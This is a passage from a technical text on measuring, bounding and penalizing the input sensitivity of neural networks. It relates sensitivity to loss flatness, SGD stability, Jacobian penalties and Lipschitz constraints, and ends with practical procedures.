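Some networks fit their training set early but do well on new data only much later, a pattern called grokking that is best known from small arithmetic tasks. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) explains the delay by the size of the weights. The network first finds a memorizing solution with large weights, and regularization then slowly shrinks them until the network reaches a structured solution with smaller weights. If the regularization is too weak, this takes longer than any practical training run. Weight norms can change without changing the function the network computes, so the theory does not directly predict input sensitivity.

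*GrokAlign* (2025) intervenes on sensitivity directly by adding the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian at the training points to the loss. Keeping that norm relatively high during training prevented grokking. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between two curves, but a high Jacobian norm probably also keeps the logits large, so the effects of steepness and scale are still hard to separate. The result is a reason to keep measuring sensitivity after training accuracy reaches 100%, since the important change may come later.

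### A monitoring procedure

1. **Fix the points before training starts.** Use the same few thousand training images and held-out images at every checkpoint, without augmentation and with the network in evaluation mode. Novak and colleagues found that sensitivity varies drastically with distance from the training data, so a change of points could pass for a change in the network.
2. Flip a few training labels, as in the earlier test for memorized noise, and add blends of each flipped image with its nearest neighbour from the same true class, where the steep part may lie.
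3. Save checkpoints at initialization and then at steadily doubling intervals, for example after 100, 200 and 400 steps. Growth is fastest early on, and evenly spaced checkpoints can miss most of it. Add one at every change of learning rate, at the first moment of 100% training accuracy and at the best validation accuracy.
4. At each checkpoint, compute the root mean square and the maximum of the centred logit norm on each set of points, along with the softmax norm, the training loss and the share of flipped labels that the network has fitted.
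5. Divide the logit norm by the standard deviation of the centred logits on the same points. Early in training this works better than dividing by the margin, because many margins are still negative or close to zero.

A least-squares fit can distinguish scale growth from memorization by finding the single factor c that best turns the centred logits at one checkpoint into those at a later one. If only the scale has changed, the fit is nearly perfect and the Jacobian norm has also grown by the factor c. For example, if the norm rises from 10 to 15 and c is 1.5, scale explains the whole rise. If c is only 1.1, scale explains a 10% increase in the norm, and the function has become about 36% steeper for other reasons.

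| Cause of a rise between two checkpoints | Norm divided by logit spread | Flipped labels fitted | Held-out error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning patterns that the classes share | rises or falls | few | falls |
| Memorizing late examples | rises | more than before | level or rising |
| Larger logits | unchanged | no change | unchanged |

The flipped labels are necessary because the norm at an individual image does not indicate whether the network has a high loss on it. Khromov and Singh found a correlation of only 0.03 between an image's loss and its logit Jacobian norm in a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10.

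Two quantities measured in the same run can also rise together without being related, and the curvature of the training loss often rises over the same period. Comparing runs that differ in one setting is more informative than correlating curves within a single run.

The same procedure should also work for language models, which Khromov and Singh left to future work. But training changes the token embeddings too, so the correction for their size has to use the typical distance between embeddings at each checkpoint, not the distance at the start of training.

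## Inferring input sensitivity from the flatness of the loss

A minimum of the training loss is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. Flatness describes how a network responds to changes in its weights, while the input Jacobian describes how it responds to changes in its input. The two are related because the first layer multiplies weights by inputs. *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (Ma and Ying, 2021) uses this fact to derive an upper bound on a network's sensitivity at its training points from the flatness of the minimum. Because it is only an upper bound, a network at a sharp minimum can still have low sensitivity. The bound can also be thousands of times larger than the actual sensitivity.

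### Weight gradients and input gradients

Let z = W₁x be the result of the first multiplication, and let g be the derivative of one output f with respect to z. The rest of the network depends on the input only through z, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{W_1}f=g\,x^{\mathsf T},\qquad \nabla_x f=W_1^{\mathsf T}g$$

The weight gradient on the left has Frobenius norm ‖g‖‖x‖, and the input gradient on the right has length at most ‖W₁‖₂‖g‖. Eliminating ‖g‖ gives

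$$\|\nabla_x f\|\;\le\;\frac{\|W_1\|_2}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_{W_1}f\|_F$$

A small change to the input x changes z, and a small change to the first-layer weights W₁ could change z in the same way. So if no small change to W₁ moves the output much, no small change to x does either, unless W₁ is large or x is small.

The link to flatness comes from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to all the weights θ. For the squared-error loss, half the average of (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² over n examples, it is

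$$H=\frac1n\sum_i\nabla_\theta f(x_i)\nabla_\theta f(x_i)^{\mathsf T}+\frac1n\sum_i\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)\nabla^2_\theta f(x_i)$$

At an interpolating minimum every error f(xᵢ) − yᵢ is zero, so the second sum vanishes. The trace of H, the sum of its eigenvalues, is then the average squared length of the weight gradient. The gradient in W₁ is part of the gradient in θ, so

$$\frac1n\sum_i\|\nabla_x f(x_i)\|^2\;\le\;\frac{\|W_1\|_2^2}{\min_i\|x_i\|^2}\;\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

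Ma and Ying prove this inequality for a single output. Summing it over several outputs gives geometric complexity on the left and the trace for the summed squared error on the right.

In a ReLU network, the trace identity holds even before the network interpolates. Within a linear region, the output is linear in each individual weight, so the diagonal entries of ∇²f are zero and the second sum adds nothing to the trace.

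The first layer's norm can change during training. In Ma and Ying's fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, it rose from 1.03 at the start to 2.01 after 10,000 iterations and 2.27 after 50,000. The factor in front of the trace therefore grew almost fivefold, mostly in the first 10,000 iterations, so an equally flat minimum allows more sensitivity late in training than early on.

The argument also extends a short way beyond the training points. For an input x near a training input x₀, the weight change

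$$V=\frac{W_1(x-x_0)\,x_0^{\mathsf T}}{\|x_0\|^2}$$

satisfies (W₁ + V)x₀ = W₁x, so moving the input to x has the same effect on the output as adding V to the weights. If ‖W₁‖₂ is 2 and x differs from x₀ by 5% of its length, V has a norm of at most 0.1. A weight gradient that stays moderate within that distance of the trained weights therefore keeps the input gradient moderate around each training example. This is more than an average at the training points can guarantee, but it rests on an assumption about how the weight gradient behaves nearby.

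### One function with three curvatures

A network with one hidden unit, f(x) = a·ReLU(wx), fits the single training example x = 1 with label 1 whenever a and w are positive and aw = 1. All such networks compute the same function, max(x, 0), whose slope at x = 1 is 1. The derivatives of f at x = 1 with respect to a and w are w and a, so the trace is a² + w² and the bound on the squared slope is w²(a² + w²).

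| a | w | True squared slope | Hessian trace | Bound from the trace | Largest stable learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 100.01 | 10,001 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 100.01 | 1.0001 | 0.02 |

Two of these networks have the same trace, but the bound is nearly exact for one and about 10,000 times too large for the other. The trace varies 50-fold although the function never changes. A sharp minimum is therefore not evidence of a sensitive network. Low sensitivity also does not imply flatness, because with a = 0, w = 100 and a label of 0, the function is constant but the trace is 10,000.

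In *Sharp minima can generalize for deep nets* (2017), Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues used rescalings of this kind to turn flat minima into sharp ones that generalize equally well. Ma and Ying conclude that flatness is not necessary for good generalization but could still be sufficient. Other researchers have responded by designing sharpness measures that rescaling does not affect.

How much the example matters in practice depends on whether training reaches such unbalanced weights. With a very small learning rate, a² − w² stays constant during training, because a² and w² change at the same rate. ReLU networks with more layers have a similar invariant, which Ma and Ying use to explain why the first layer doesn't grow on its own. The invariant keeps balanced weights balanced, but it also preserves any initial imbalance.

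### Bounds that use every layer

Dherin and colleagues apply the same argument at each layer. Let h_{i−1}(x) be the input to layer i, so that h₀(x) = x. A small change to x changes h_{i−1}, and a change to the weights of layer i could have had the same effect on everything after it. Adding up the layers gives what they call the transfer theorem. For d inputs, k outputs and L layers,

$$\|J(x)\|_F^2\le\frac{\|\nabla_\theta f(x)\|_F^2}{T_1^2+\dots+T_L^2},\qquad T_i^2=\frac{1+\|h_{i-1}(x)\|^2}{\min(d,k)\,\|W_i\|_2^2\,\|\nabla_x h_{i-1}(x)\|_2^2}$$

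The 1 in the numerator comes from the biases. The paper's main text has h_i where the proof correctly has h_{i−1}.

In the one-unit network, which has no biases, T₁² = 1/w² and T₂² = 1/a². The bound is (a² + w²)/(1/a² + 1/w²) = a²w², which is 1 for all three settings of the weights. The theorem is not this accurate in general. Each layer gives a bound of its own, the squared gradient with respect to its weights divided by T_i², and the theorem's bound is a weighted average of these. The smallest single-layer bound is therefore always at least as tight as the theorem's. In a network without biases, it also doesn't change when one layer's weights are scaled up by a constant factor and the next layer's are scaled down by the same factor.

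For any layer after the first, T_i contains the spectral norm of the input Jacobian of all the layers below it, so computing the bound takes more work than computing J(x). The theorem is better suited to explaining why sensitivity should fall when weight gradients fall, which follows as long as the T_i do not shrink faster than the gradients.

Gamba and colleagues prove the first-layer inequality for networks with several outputs, using the spectral norm of the Jacobian. They also derive a version for the gradient of the loss. For squared error, near a minimum,

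$$\frac{\min_i\|x_i\|^2}{\|W_1\|_2^2}\;\frac1n\sum_i\|\nabla_x \ell_i\|^2\;\lesssim\;2\,\ell_{\max}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i and ℓ_max is the largest of these losses. The factor 2ℓ_max is the largest squared error. As noted earlier, the loss gradient shrinks with the errors, so this version says little about the sensitivity of a network that has fitted its data.

A corollary replaces the trace with the covariance of the gradient noise in stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using a small random batch of examples at each step. As printed, the corollary is missing a factor of the batch size, which was 128 in the experiments.

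### Why SGD settles at flat minima

Many sharp minima exist, so flatness can explain low sensitivity only if training avoids them. Near an interpolating minimum, the error on example i is approximately gᵢ·δ, where gᵢ is now the full weight gradient ∇_θ f(xᵢ) and δ is the displacement of the weights from the minimum. A step on that example with learning rate η changes δ to δ − η gᵢ(gᵢ·δ). If such steps make δ grow on average, SGD cannot stay at the minimum.

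Each step of full-batch gradient descent multiplies the component of δ along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. This component grows if λ is above 2/η, so stability limits only the largest eigenvalue. With one output and n examples, H can have n nonzero eigenvalues, so its trace can be as large as 2n/η.

Wu and Su (2023), in *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove a much stronger limit for SGD with one example per step: at a stable minimum, the trace is at most 2/η. A single step is enough to see why. Suppose δ is random, with variance 1 in each of p weight directions, so that its expected squared length is p. After one step the expected squared length is

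$$p-2\eta\,\mathbb E\|g_i\|^2+\eta^2\,\mathbb E\|g_i\|^4$$

It must not exceed p, so η E‖gᵢ‖⁴ can be at most 2E‖gᵢ‖². The average of ‖gᵢ‖⁴ is at least the square of the average of ‖gᵢ‖², which is the trace, and the limit follows. The same calculation for batches of B independently drawn examples gives

$$\mathrm{tr}(H)\le\frac{2B}{\eta}$$

Larger learning rates and smaller batches therefore rule out more minima. In the one-unit example, where B and n are both 1, SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 can settle at a = w = 1 but not at either of the unbalanced settings.

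Together, this limit and the first-layer inequality bound the input gradient in terms of quantities known from the training run. Suppose the first layer's norm is 2.27, every input has length at least 10, and the learning rate is 0.1. The root mean square length of the input gradient is then at most about 1 with one example per step, and about 4.5 with 20 examples per step.

Ma and Ying had earlier proved that the average of the 2k-th power of any single weight's gradient is at most 2ᵏBᵏ⁻¹/ηᵏ if the k-th moment of δ is stable. Summing the k = 1 bounds over p weights limits the trace to 2p/η. This bound does not depend on the batch size, and it becomes weaker as networks grow. The convolutional networks of Gamba and colleagues had 98,730 parameters at width 16 and 1,556,106 at width 64, so at a fixed learning rate the bound rose about 16-fold. Their measured Jacobian norms fell over the same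 range, as part of the double descent described earlier.

The limit on the trace assumes that SGD converges to an exact minimum. Wu and Su point out that large models trained with a high learning rate often move around a region of low loss for a long time without converging. In that case, a weaker condition limits only the Frobenius norm of H, to the order of 1/η. If H has r equal nonzero eigenvalues, its trace is √r times its Frobenius norm, so for a large network this condition may leave the trace almost unconstrained.

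### Two models in which flatness is enough

The factor ‖W₁‖₂ makes the general bound awkward, but simple models can do without it. Wu and Su study a linear model with two weights per input, f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼbⱼxⱼ, whose input gradient has the entries aⱼbⱼ. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the trace is about Σⱼ(aⱼ² + bⱼ²). Since a² + b² is never less than 2|ab|,

$$\|\nabla_x f\|\;\le\;\sum_j|a_jb_j|\;\lesssim\;\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(H)\;\le\;\frac1\eta$$

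for a minimum that is stable for SGD with one example per step. Full-batch gradient descent, given enough examples, keeps only each individual |aⱼbⱼ| below about 1/η. With 1,000 inputs, the gradient could then be as long as 32/η.

They trained this model with 1,000 inputs on 300 examples of a function that depends on only three of the inputs. As the learning rate η rose, the trace at the minima SGD found stayed close to 2/η, and the test error fell. With full-batch gradient descent, the curvature and the test error barely changed. SGD also ended with aⱼ² ≈ bⱼ² however unbalanced the initial weights were, whereas gradient descent kept the imbalance. This weakens the case that the rescaling counterexample describes SGD, at least in this model.

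The other model is a two-layer ReLU network, f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x). At any input, the length of its input gradient is at most the path norm Σⱼ|aⱼ|‖wⱼ‖. For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere of radius √d, and with enough examples, tr(H) is about ½Σⱼ(‖wⱼ‖² + d aⱼ²), which is at least √d times the path norm. The network's global Lipschitz constant is then at most about tr(H)/√d, or 2/(η√d) at a minimum that is stable for SGD. With 100 input dimensions and a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is about 2.

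Here flatness limits sensitivity over the whole input space because the inputs cover every direction equally. Photographs do not cover every direction equally, so flatness on a set of training images need not limit sensitivity elsewhere. For example, a ReLU unit that is off at every training image adds nothing to the trace, no matter how steep the function is where the unit switches on.

Wu and Su also trained a network of this kind, with 100 inputs, 100 hidden units and 300 examples, starting from large weights so that a small initial function could not account for the result. The trace and the path norm both fell as the learning rate rose. The trace decreased during training until it was below 2/η. The stability condition does not explain this decline, because it describes only where SGD can stay, not how it gets there.

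### Learning rate and batch size in image classifiers

Ma and Ying compared the root mean square weight gradient with the root mean square input gradient in fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST and convolutional networks (VGG-11) on CIFAR-10. They varied the learning rate at a batch size of 20, and the batch size at a learning rate of 0.1. The two gradients are strongly correlated in the scatter plots, though Ma and Ying report no correlation coefficient. Large learning rates and small batches tend to give small values of both gradients. Part of the correlation could come from output scale, because multiplying the network's function by a constant multiplies both gradients by that constant.

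In the ResNet18 runs described earlier, Dherin and colleagues found the same effects on geometric complexity. Smaller batches and larger learning rates also gave higher test accuracy. They trained with plain SGD to isolate the effect, and report very similar conclusions when they repeated most of their experiments with momentum and with Adam.

They explain the effect without using stability. A gradient step of size η on a batch approximately follows the continuous downhill path of a modified loss, which is the batch loss plus η/4 times the squared length of its gradient. Expanding the extra term produces

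$$\frac{\eta}{4B}\cdot\frac1B\sum_{x,i}\epsilon_i(x)^2\,\|\nabla_\theta f_i(x)\|^2$$

where ε_i(x) is the predicted probability of class i minus its target of 0 or 1. This penalizes large weight gradients in proportion to η/B, and by the transfer theorem it should also lower the input gradients. The expansion also contains inner products between the gradients of different examples and of different outputs, and the penalty is only effective if these are small or positive.

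The penalty is weighted by ε², so it shrinks as the network fits its data. The weight falls from 0.25 at an error of 0.5 to 0.0001 at an error of 0.01. This mechanism should therefore act mostly early in training, while the stability limit applies at the end. Wu and Su object that the modified loss describes SGD accurately only for a limited time, so it cannot explain which minimum SGD eventually reaches. Both explanations may be right, for different phases of training.

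A more direct test is to change flatness deliberately. Dherin and colleagues did this by adding a penalty on the squared length of the loss gradient, which pushes training towards flatter regions. Geometric complexity fell as the penalty grew stronger. The logits may have shrunk too, though, so a result corrected for their scale would be more convincing.

### Where flatness and sensitivity part

With cross-entropy loss, the curvature depends on confidence as well as on gradients. If the earlier two-class network with logits (cz/2, −cz/2) uses ReLU, a correctly labelled image contributes p(1 − p) times the squared weight gradient of the margin cz to the trace. At z = 2, raising c from 1 to 5 lowers p(1 − p) from 0.105 to 0.000045 and multiplies the squared gradient by at most 25. The contribution to the trace therefore falls more than 90-fold, while the logits become five times as steep.

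This makes the evidence from Gamba and colleagues harder to interpret, because they trained with cross-entropy. Among networks wide enough to interpolate, those with larger Jacobian norms had larger Hessian traces and top eigenvalues. But wider networks also fit their data faster and probably more confidently, which by itself lowers the curvature. Width may explain some of the correlation.

**Small inputs.** In the one-unit network, take a = w = 10 and a training example x = 0.01 with label 1. The trace is 0.02, a hundred times smaller than in the flattest row of the table, but the slope is 100. Inputs this small are unusual after normalization. However, a dataset may contain a few nearly black images, and one is enough to make min‖xᵢ‖ tiny and the bound useless.

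**Convolutional layers.** The derivation needs a separate weight for every pair of input and hidden unit, but a convolutional layer reuses the same filter at many places. Suppose a filter w processes two patches u and v of an image, and the output is a(w·u) + b(w·v) with a = 1 and b = −1. If the patches are identical and w is perpendicular to them, every weight derivative is zero, so an image with label 0 is fitted exactly at a trace of zero. The input gradient, however, is (w, −w), of length √2‖w‖. Ma and Ying list convolutional networks among the models their argument covers, but this example shows that the argument needs a further assumption to cover them. The transfer theorem's proof also assumes fully connected layers. The link between flatness and sensitivity in VGG-11 and ResNet18 is therefore supported only by the experiments.

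Measuring sensitivity directly avoids all three problems and takes less computation. Gamba and colleagues estimated the Hessian trace with 100 random vectors, each of which takes about two backward passes per image, whereas estimating geometric complexity needs only one backward pass per image.

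## Deciding whether to penalize the Jacobian norm

Adding the Jacobian norm to the training loss reliably makes a network less sensitive to its input. In published experiments, this raised test accuracy mainly when labelled examples were scarce, and it increased resistance to adversarial examples more consistently. These experiments also test whether low sensitivity causes good generalization, because they change the sensitivity directly.

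### The penalized loss and the training step

Hoffman and colleagues minimize

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathcal L_0(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\|J(x)\|_F^2$$

where L₀ is the ordinary loss on the batch B, J is the logit Jacobian and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum divided by |B| is the geometric complexity of the network on the batch. A training step has four parts.

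1. Run the network on the batch and compute the ordinary loss.
2. Estimate the squared Jacobian norm at each image with one random probe, storing the intermediate results of the backward pass.
3. Multiply the average estimate by λ/2 and add it to the loss.
4. Backpropagate the total to the weights. Since the penalty is itself built from a derivative, this step differentiates through a derivative.

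For the network f(x) = a·ReLU(wx + b), the Jacobian is aw while the unit is on, so the penalty is λa²w²/2. Its derivatives are λaw² with respect to a, λa²w with respect to w, and zero with respect to b. If the unit switches off, the penalty drops abruptly to zero, and the derivatives don't reflect this drop. In *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, Varga and colleagues note this discontinuity but report no training problems that they could attribute to it. They suspect that a single update usually switches few units on or off.

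Dherin and colleagues had to stop their penalized ResNet18 runs on CIFAR-10 early because the penalty took so long to compute. For Hoffman and colleagues, who trained a similar network on the same images, using one probe per image no more than about doubled the computation needed for training, so a single probe would probably have let Dherin and colleagues finish their runs.

A value of λ from one study is rarely right for another. Hoffman and colleagues include a factor of 1/2 in the penalty, and Dherin and colleagues do not. The penalty also depends on the scale of the inputs, so multiplying them all by 10 divides it by 100. On CIFAR-10, the largest λ that Dherin and colleagues tried was 0.00001, while Hoffman and colleagues used 0.01.

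### Penalties on the logits, the loss and the layers

A penalty on the logit Jacobian can shrink the logits without changing any decision. For example, suppose training adjusts only c in the earlier two-class network with logits (cz/2, −cz/2), and the input is an image of class 1 with z = 2.

| λ | Best c | Squared logit norm | Probability of class 1 | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
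| 0.01 | 2.53 | 3.2 | 0.99 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 1.3 | 0.96 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.81 | 2 |

The norm falls 12-fold, but the classifier is exactly as easy to fool as before. By the distance bound of Sokolić and colleagues in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, what has to be small is the Jacobian relative to the classifier's lead. (The constraints printed in the paper multiply the lead by the desired distance where they should divide.)

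Drucker and LeCun proposed penalizing the gradient of the loss in 1991 and called the method double backpropagation. For cross-entropy, this gradient is

$$\nabla_x \ell = J(x)^{\mathsf T}(p-y)$$

where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. One backward pass gives it exactly, with no random probe. As noted earlier, though, it shrinks as the network fits the example. Raising c from 1 to 5 in the two-class network multiplies the squared logit norm by 25 and divides the squared loss gradient by about 276,000. The loss-gradient penalty therefore acts mostly on examples that the network gets wrong or is unsure of. This probably explains why Varga and colleagues needed a strength of 50 for it on MNIST, compared with about 0.03 for the logit penalty, and found it harder to tune.

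Sokolić and colleagues penalize the softmax Jacobian, which also vanishes when predictions are confident. In Varga and colleagues' MNIST experiments, this penalty consistently performed worse than the logit and loss-gradient penalties.

Other penalties apply to each layer separately. Spectral regularization adds the squared spectral norm of every weight matrix to the loss, which lowers the product bound on the Lipschitz constant without an extra pass through the data. Dherin and colleagues found that spectral regularization lowered geometric complexity in a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. It can also change the weights without changing the function, as the swap to identity matrices did in the earlier worked example.

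Researchers have also penalized each layer's Jacobian instead of the whole network's, to reduce computation. Hoffman and colleagues argue that this restricts a network more than necessary, and cite reports that it lowers accuracy on ordinary test images.

### Hard limits on the Lipschitz constant

A penalty on the Jacobian norm discourages sensitivity but doesn't guarantee a limit on it. To enforce a limit, one can rescale each weight matrix after every update so that its spectral norm is at most 1. The product of the layer norms, usually too loose a bound to be useful, then guarantees that a ReLU network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so a small change to the input can't cause a larger change in the output.

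Béthune and colleagues (2022) argue in *Pay attention to your loss* that classifiers with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can still fit any decision boundary. A simple construction shows why. For an image x, let d_cat and d_truck be the distances to the nearest training photograph of each class. The score

$$f(x)=\tfrac12\big(d_{\text{truck}}(x)-d_{\text{cat}}(x)\big)$$

never changes faster than x does, and it has the right sign at every training photograph as long as no photograph appears under both labels. It fits random labels just as well, so the constraint alone does not prevent memorization.

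The constraint limits the size of the score. If two photographs with different labels are a distance of 4 apart, their scores in favour of the correct class cannot both exceed 2. Suppose the probability of the correct class is 1/(1 + e^(−τs)), where s is this score. At s = 2, the loss is 0.6 for τ = 0.1, 0.13 for τ = 1 and practically zero for τ = 10. With a small τ, increasing the margins of easy images reduces the loss more than separating close pairs does. A large τ favours accuracy. Béthune and colleagues therefore use the loss settings to control the balance between accuracy and robustness.

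Limiting the norm of each layer's weights restricts a network more than limiting the Lipschitz constant of the whole function. The function |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but a two-layer ReLU network whose weight matrices have norms of at most 1 can represent only |x|/2, because the units for positive and negative x have to share each matrix's norm.

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (Newhouse et al., 2025) reports a similar tradeoff in language models. An ordinary transformer of about 145 million parameters predicted 39% of next tokens correctly. The constrained model matched it only when the certified upper bound on its Lipschitz constant was allowed to rise to about 10²⁶⁴. With a far smaller bound, accuracy was about 21%. A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to be a useful guarantee, although the model's actual sensitivity may be moderate.

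### Test accuracy with few examples and with many

Hoffman and colleagues trained small convolutional networks with weight decay, dropout, the Jacobian penalty or all three. The table gives test accuracy in percent, and the last column gives the average Jacobian norm of the networks trained on all of CIFAR-10.

| Added to training | MNIST, 300 images | MNIST, 60,000 | CIFAR-10, 300 images | CIFAR-10, 50,000 | Jacobian norm |
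|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 90.4 | 98.9 | 26.6 | 76.8 | 115 |
| weight decay | 91.2 | 99.2 | 26.6 | 77.8 | 29 |
| dropout | 91.6 | 98.6 | 31.4 | 80.7 | 184 |
| Jacobian penalty | 91.3 | 99.0 | 30.0 | 75.4 | 4 |
| all three | 92.7 | 99.1 | 33.4 | 78.6 | 5 |

With 300 training images, the Jacobian penalty raised accuracy by about 1 point on MNIST and 3 on CIFAR-10, and combining it with the other methods helped further. With the full training sets, it made no clear difference to accuracy on MNIST and lowered it by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10.

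The penalty may have hurt results on CIFAR-10 because its strength was badly chosen. The value λ = 0.01 was reused from MNIST without tuning. The unpenalized CIFAR-10 network has a Jacobian norm of 115, so its penalty would be about 0.005 × 115² = 66, compared with a cross-entropy loss of 2.3 for guessing among ten classes. The corresponding penalty on MNIST would be about 5.

Varga and colleagues did tune the penalty strength. Besides the two gradient penalties, they tried a confidence penalty, which discourages very confident predictions and uses no derivatives with respect to the input.

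| Training set | No penalty | Logit Jacobian | Loss gradient | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2,000 images | 97.39 | 97.79 | 97.89 | 97.57 |
| CIFAR-10, 2,000 images | 55.63 | 59.24 | 57.45 | 58.30 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images with augmentation, best strength | 93.71 | 93.74 | 94.14 | not tried |

The first two rows are averages over ten randomly drawn training sets, and the gain of 3.6 points on the small CIFAR-10 set is much larger than the noise. A practitioner may gain less than the table shows. For MNIST, Varga and colleagues tuned the penalty strengths on 10,000 additional labelled images, which someone with only 2,000 labels would not have. If they held out 400 images for tuning, the standard error of an accuracy near 97% would be about 0.85 points, twice the gain from the logit penalty.

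On the full, augmented training set, the logit penalty did not improve test accuracy. The loss-gradient penalty raised it by 0.43 percentage points, or 43 test images, at the best of seven strengths. But each setting was run only once, and choosing the best strength on the test set overstates the gain. Six of the seven strengths beat the baseline, but that could also happen if the single baseline run had been unlucky.

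Weight decay does not account for the small-data gain. On 2,000 MNIST images, weight decay alone raised accuracy from 97.25% to 97.40%, and adding the logit penalty raised it to 97.73%. Varga and colleagues used augmentation only in the experiment on the full set, so their results do not show whether augmentation or the extra data removed the penalty's benefit.

Dherin and colleagues report higher test accuracy and lower geometric complexity with stronger penalties, both for a fully connected network trained on MNIST with five seeds and for a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with one seed. They stopped the CIFAR-10 runs before accuracy had peaked, so the penalty may only have made that network learn faster. They also cite Sokolić and colleagues as reporting gains in test accuracy.

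Having few training examples does not guarantee that a Jacobian penalty will help. Karakasis and Sidiropoulos trained neural networks without weight decay on six tabular datasets, each with only 150 to 260 training examples. The best network used a Jacobian penalty on two of the six. Their tensor-product models did best on all six with the penalty that averages over small cubes around the training points. However, these models were less accurate than the best neural network on data from a robot arm, with a relative error of 0.24 compared with 0.05.

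### Resistance to noise and attack

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Hoffman and colleagues found that networks trained with the Jacobian penalty kept more of their accuracy under random noise and under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the shortest perturbation that changes the prediction. They report that a penalty of suitable strength typically doubled the length of the perturbation needed to change the prediction, with little loss of accuracy on clean images.

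Penalizing the Jacobian norm also improved resistance to attacks in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet with weight decay, random cropping and flipping. This benefit therefore seems to depend less on the dataset being small than the gain in accuracy does, although the ImageNet result comes from a single run per penalty strength. Resistance to random noise did not visibly improve on ImageNet. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the network was already resistant to noise, which fits the small effect of random noise calculated earlier.

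The Jacobian penalty also outperformed adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images. But the adversarial training used a single-step attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.01, while one of the test attacks could change MNIST pixels by up to 0.125. Adversarial training with a stronger attack might well have outperformed the penalty.

Attacks that follow the gradient of the loss can also miss a nearby adversarial example because the gradient has become small. When Hoffman and colleagues combined the penalty with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, they got mixed results under such an attack, and they suspect that it overestimated the distance to adversarial examples. To show that a penalized network is robust, one therefore needs to attack the logits as well as the loss.

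### Whether low sensitivity causes good generalization

The clearest support for a causal effect comes from an experiment by Varga and colleagues. They fitted a network to 100 noisy points from sin(5x) and penalized its slope only at those points. The best penalty strength cut the mean squared error from 0.00017 to 0.00002, and the function became smoother everywhere, not just at the points. The network could have learned steps instead, flat at each point and steep in between, but gradient descent found them only when the researchers added a copy of every point 0.001 away.

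In Hoffman and colleagues' full CIFAR-10 results, the least sensitive network was the least accurate, and the most accurate network, trained with dropout, had a Jacobian norm 60% higher than the network trained without regularization. This comparison does not refute a causal effect of the norm on accuracy, because the norms are not corrected for logit scale and the penalty was too strong. But it shows that lowering the norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for better accuracy.

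The small-data gains show that the penalty helps, but not that it helps by lowering sensitivity. The confidence penalty achieved 2.7 of the 3.6 points gained on the small CIFAR-10 set, so smaller logits could account for much of the effect. A better experiment would compare a penalized network with a control that has the same spread of logits and training loss.

Khromov and Singh suggest a reason why explicit penalties are rarely used in practice outside special cases such as generative adversarial networks (which train one network to produce images that another cannot distinguish from real ones). Larger networks already become smoother without a penalty, so adding one may help little. Their finding that an explicit constraint can flatten the double descent peak fits this explanation, as does the difference between neural networks and tensor models on the tabular data. But the extra computation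 and tuning that a penalty requires, and the success of augmentation, could explain the low uptake equally well. Measuring the gain from a tuned penalty at several widths would help separate these explanations. If Khromov and Singh are right, the gain should be largest near the interpolation threshold.

I think low sensitivity improves generalization when the training data only loosely constrain the function, but has only a minor effect when a large, augmented dataset already determines it.

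### A procedure

1. **Settle the purpose.** For higher accuracy on a dataset the size of CIFAR-10 with good augmentation, a Jacobian penalty is probably not worth the computation. It is worth trying with at most a few thousand labelled examples, or when small perturbations of the input matter. A guarantee requires a hard constraint.
2. Tune weight decay, augmentation and dropout first. They take less computation, and the penalty should have to improve on the best combination of them.
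3. Start with the logit penalty and one probe per image. Try the loss gradient as well if there is time to tune it carefully.
4. Set the range of strengths from the unpenalized network. The value λ₀ = 2 ln(k)/GC, for k classes and geometric complexity GC, makes the penalty on that network equal to the loss of guessing. For Hoffman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, λ₀ is about 0.00035, so their λ was almost 30 times larger. A reasonable grid runs from λ₀/100 to 3λ₀ in threefold steps.
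5. Choose the strength by validation accuracy over several seeds, with cross-validation if the dataset is small. To save runs, one can copy the schedule of Karakasis and Sidiropoulos, who train to convergence with a weak penalty, multiply λ by a constant, continue from the same weights, and keep the model with the best validation score.
6. Compare the final network with one trained with a confidence penalty. If the two do equally well, the cheaper method is enough.

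The clearest sign of over-smoothing is a drop in training accuracy on correctly labelled examples. Before that, the network may start to confuse classes that look alike, because separating them requires the steepest slopes. If the Jacobian norm of the logits falls but its ratio to the margin does not, the penalty is only shrinking the logits.

Too strong a penalty can be worse than no penalty. In the sine experiment, the best strength was 0.03, and at a strength of 1 the error was 30 times as large as without the penalty. The loss-gradient penalty can fail suddenly, because a classifier that gives every image the same probabilities has a loss gradient of zero and so incurs no penalty. In one of Varga and colleagues' MNIST experiments, accuracy rose until the strength reached about 20 and then collapsed, but in others the best strength was 50.
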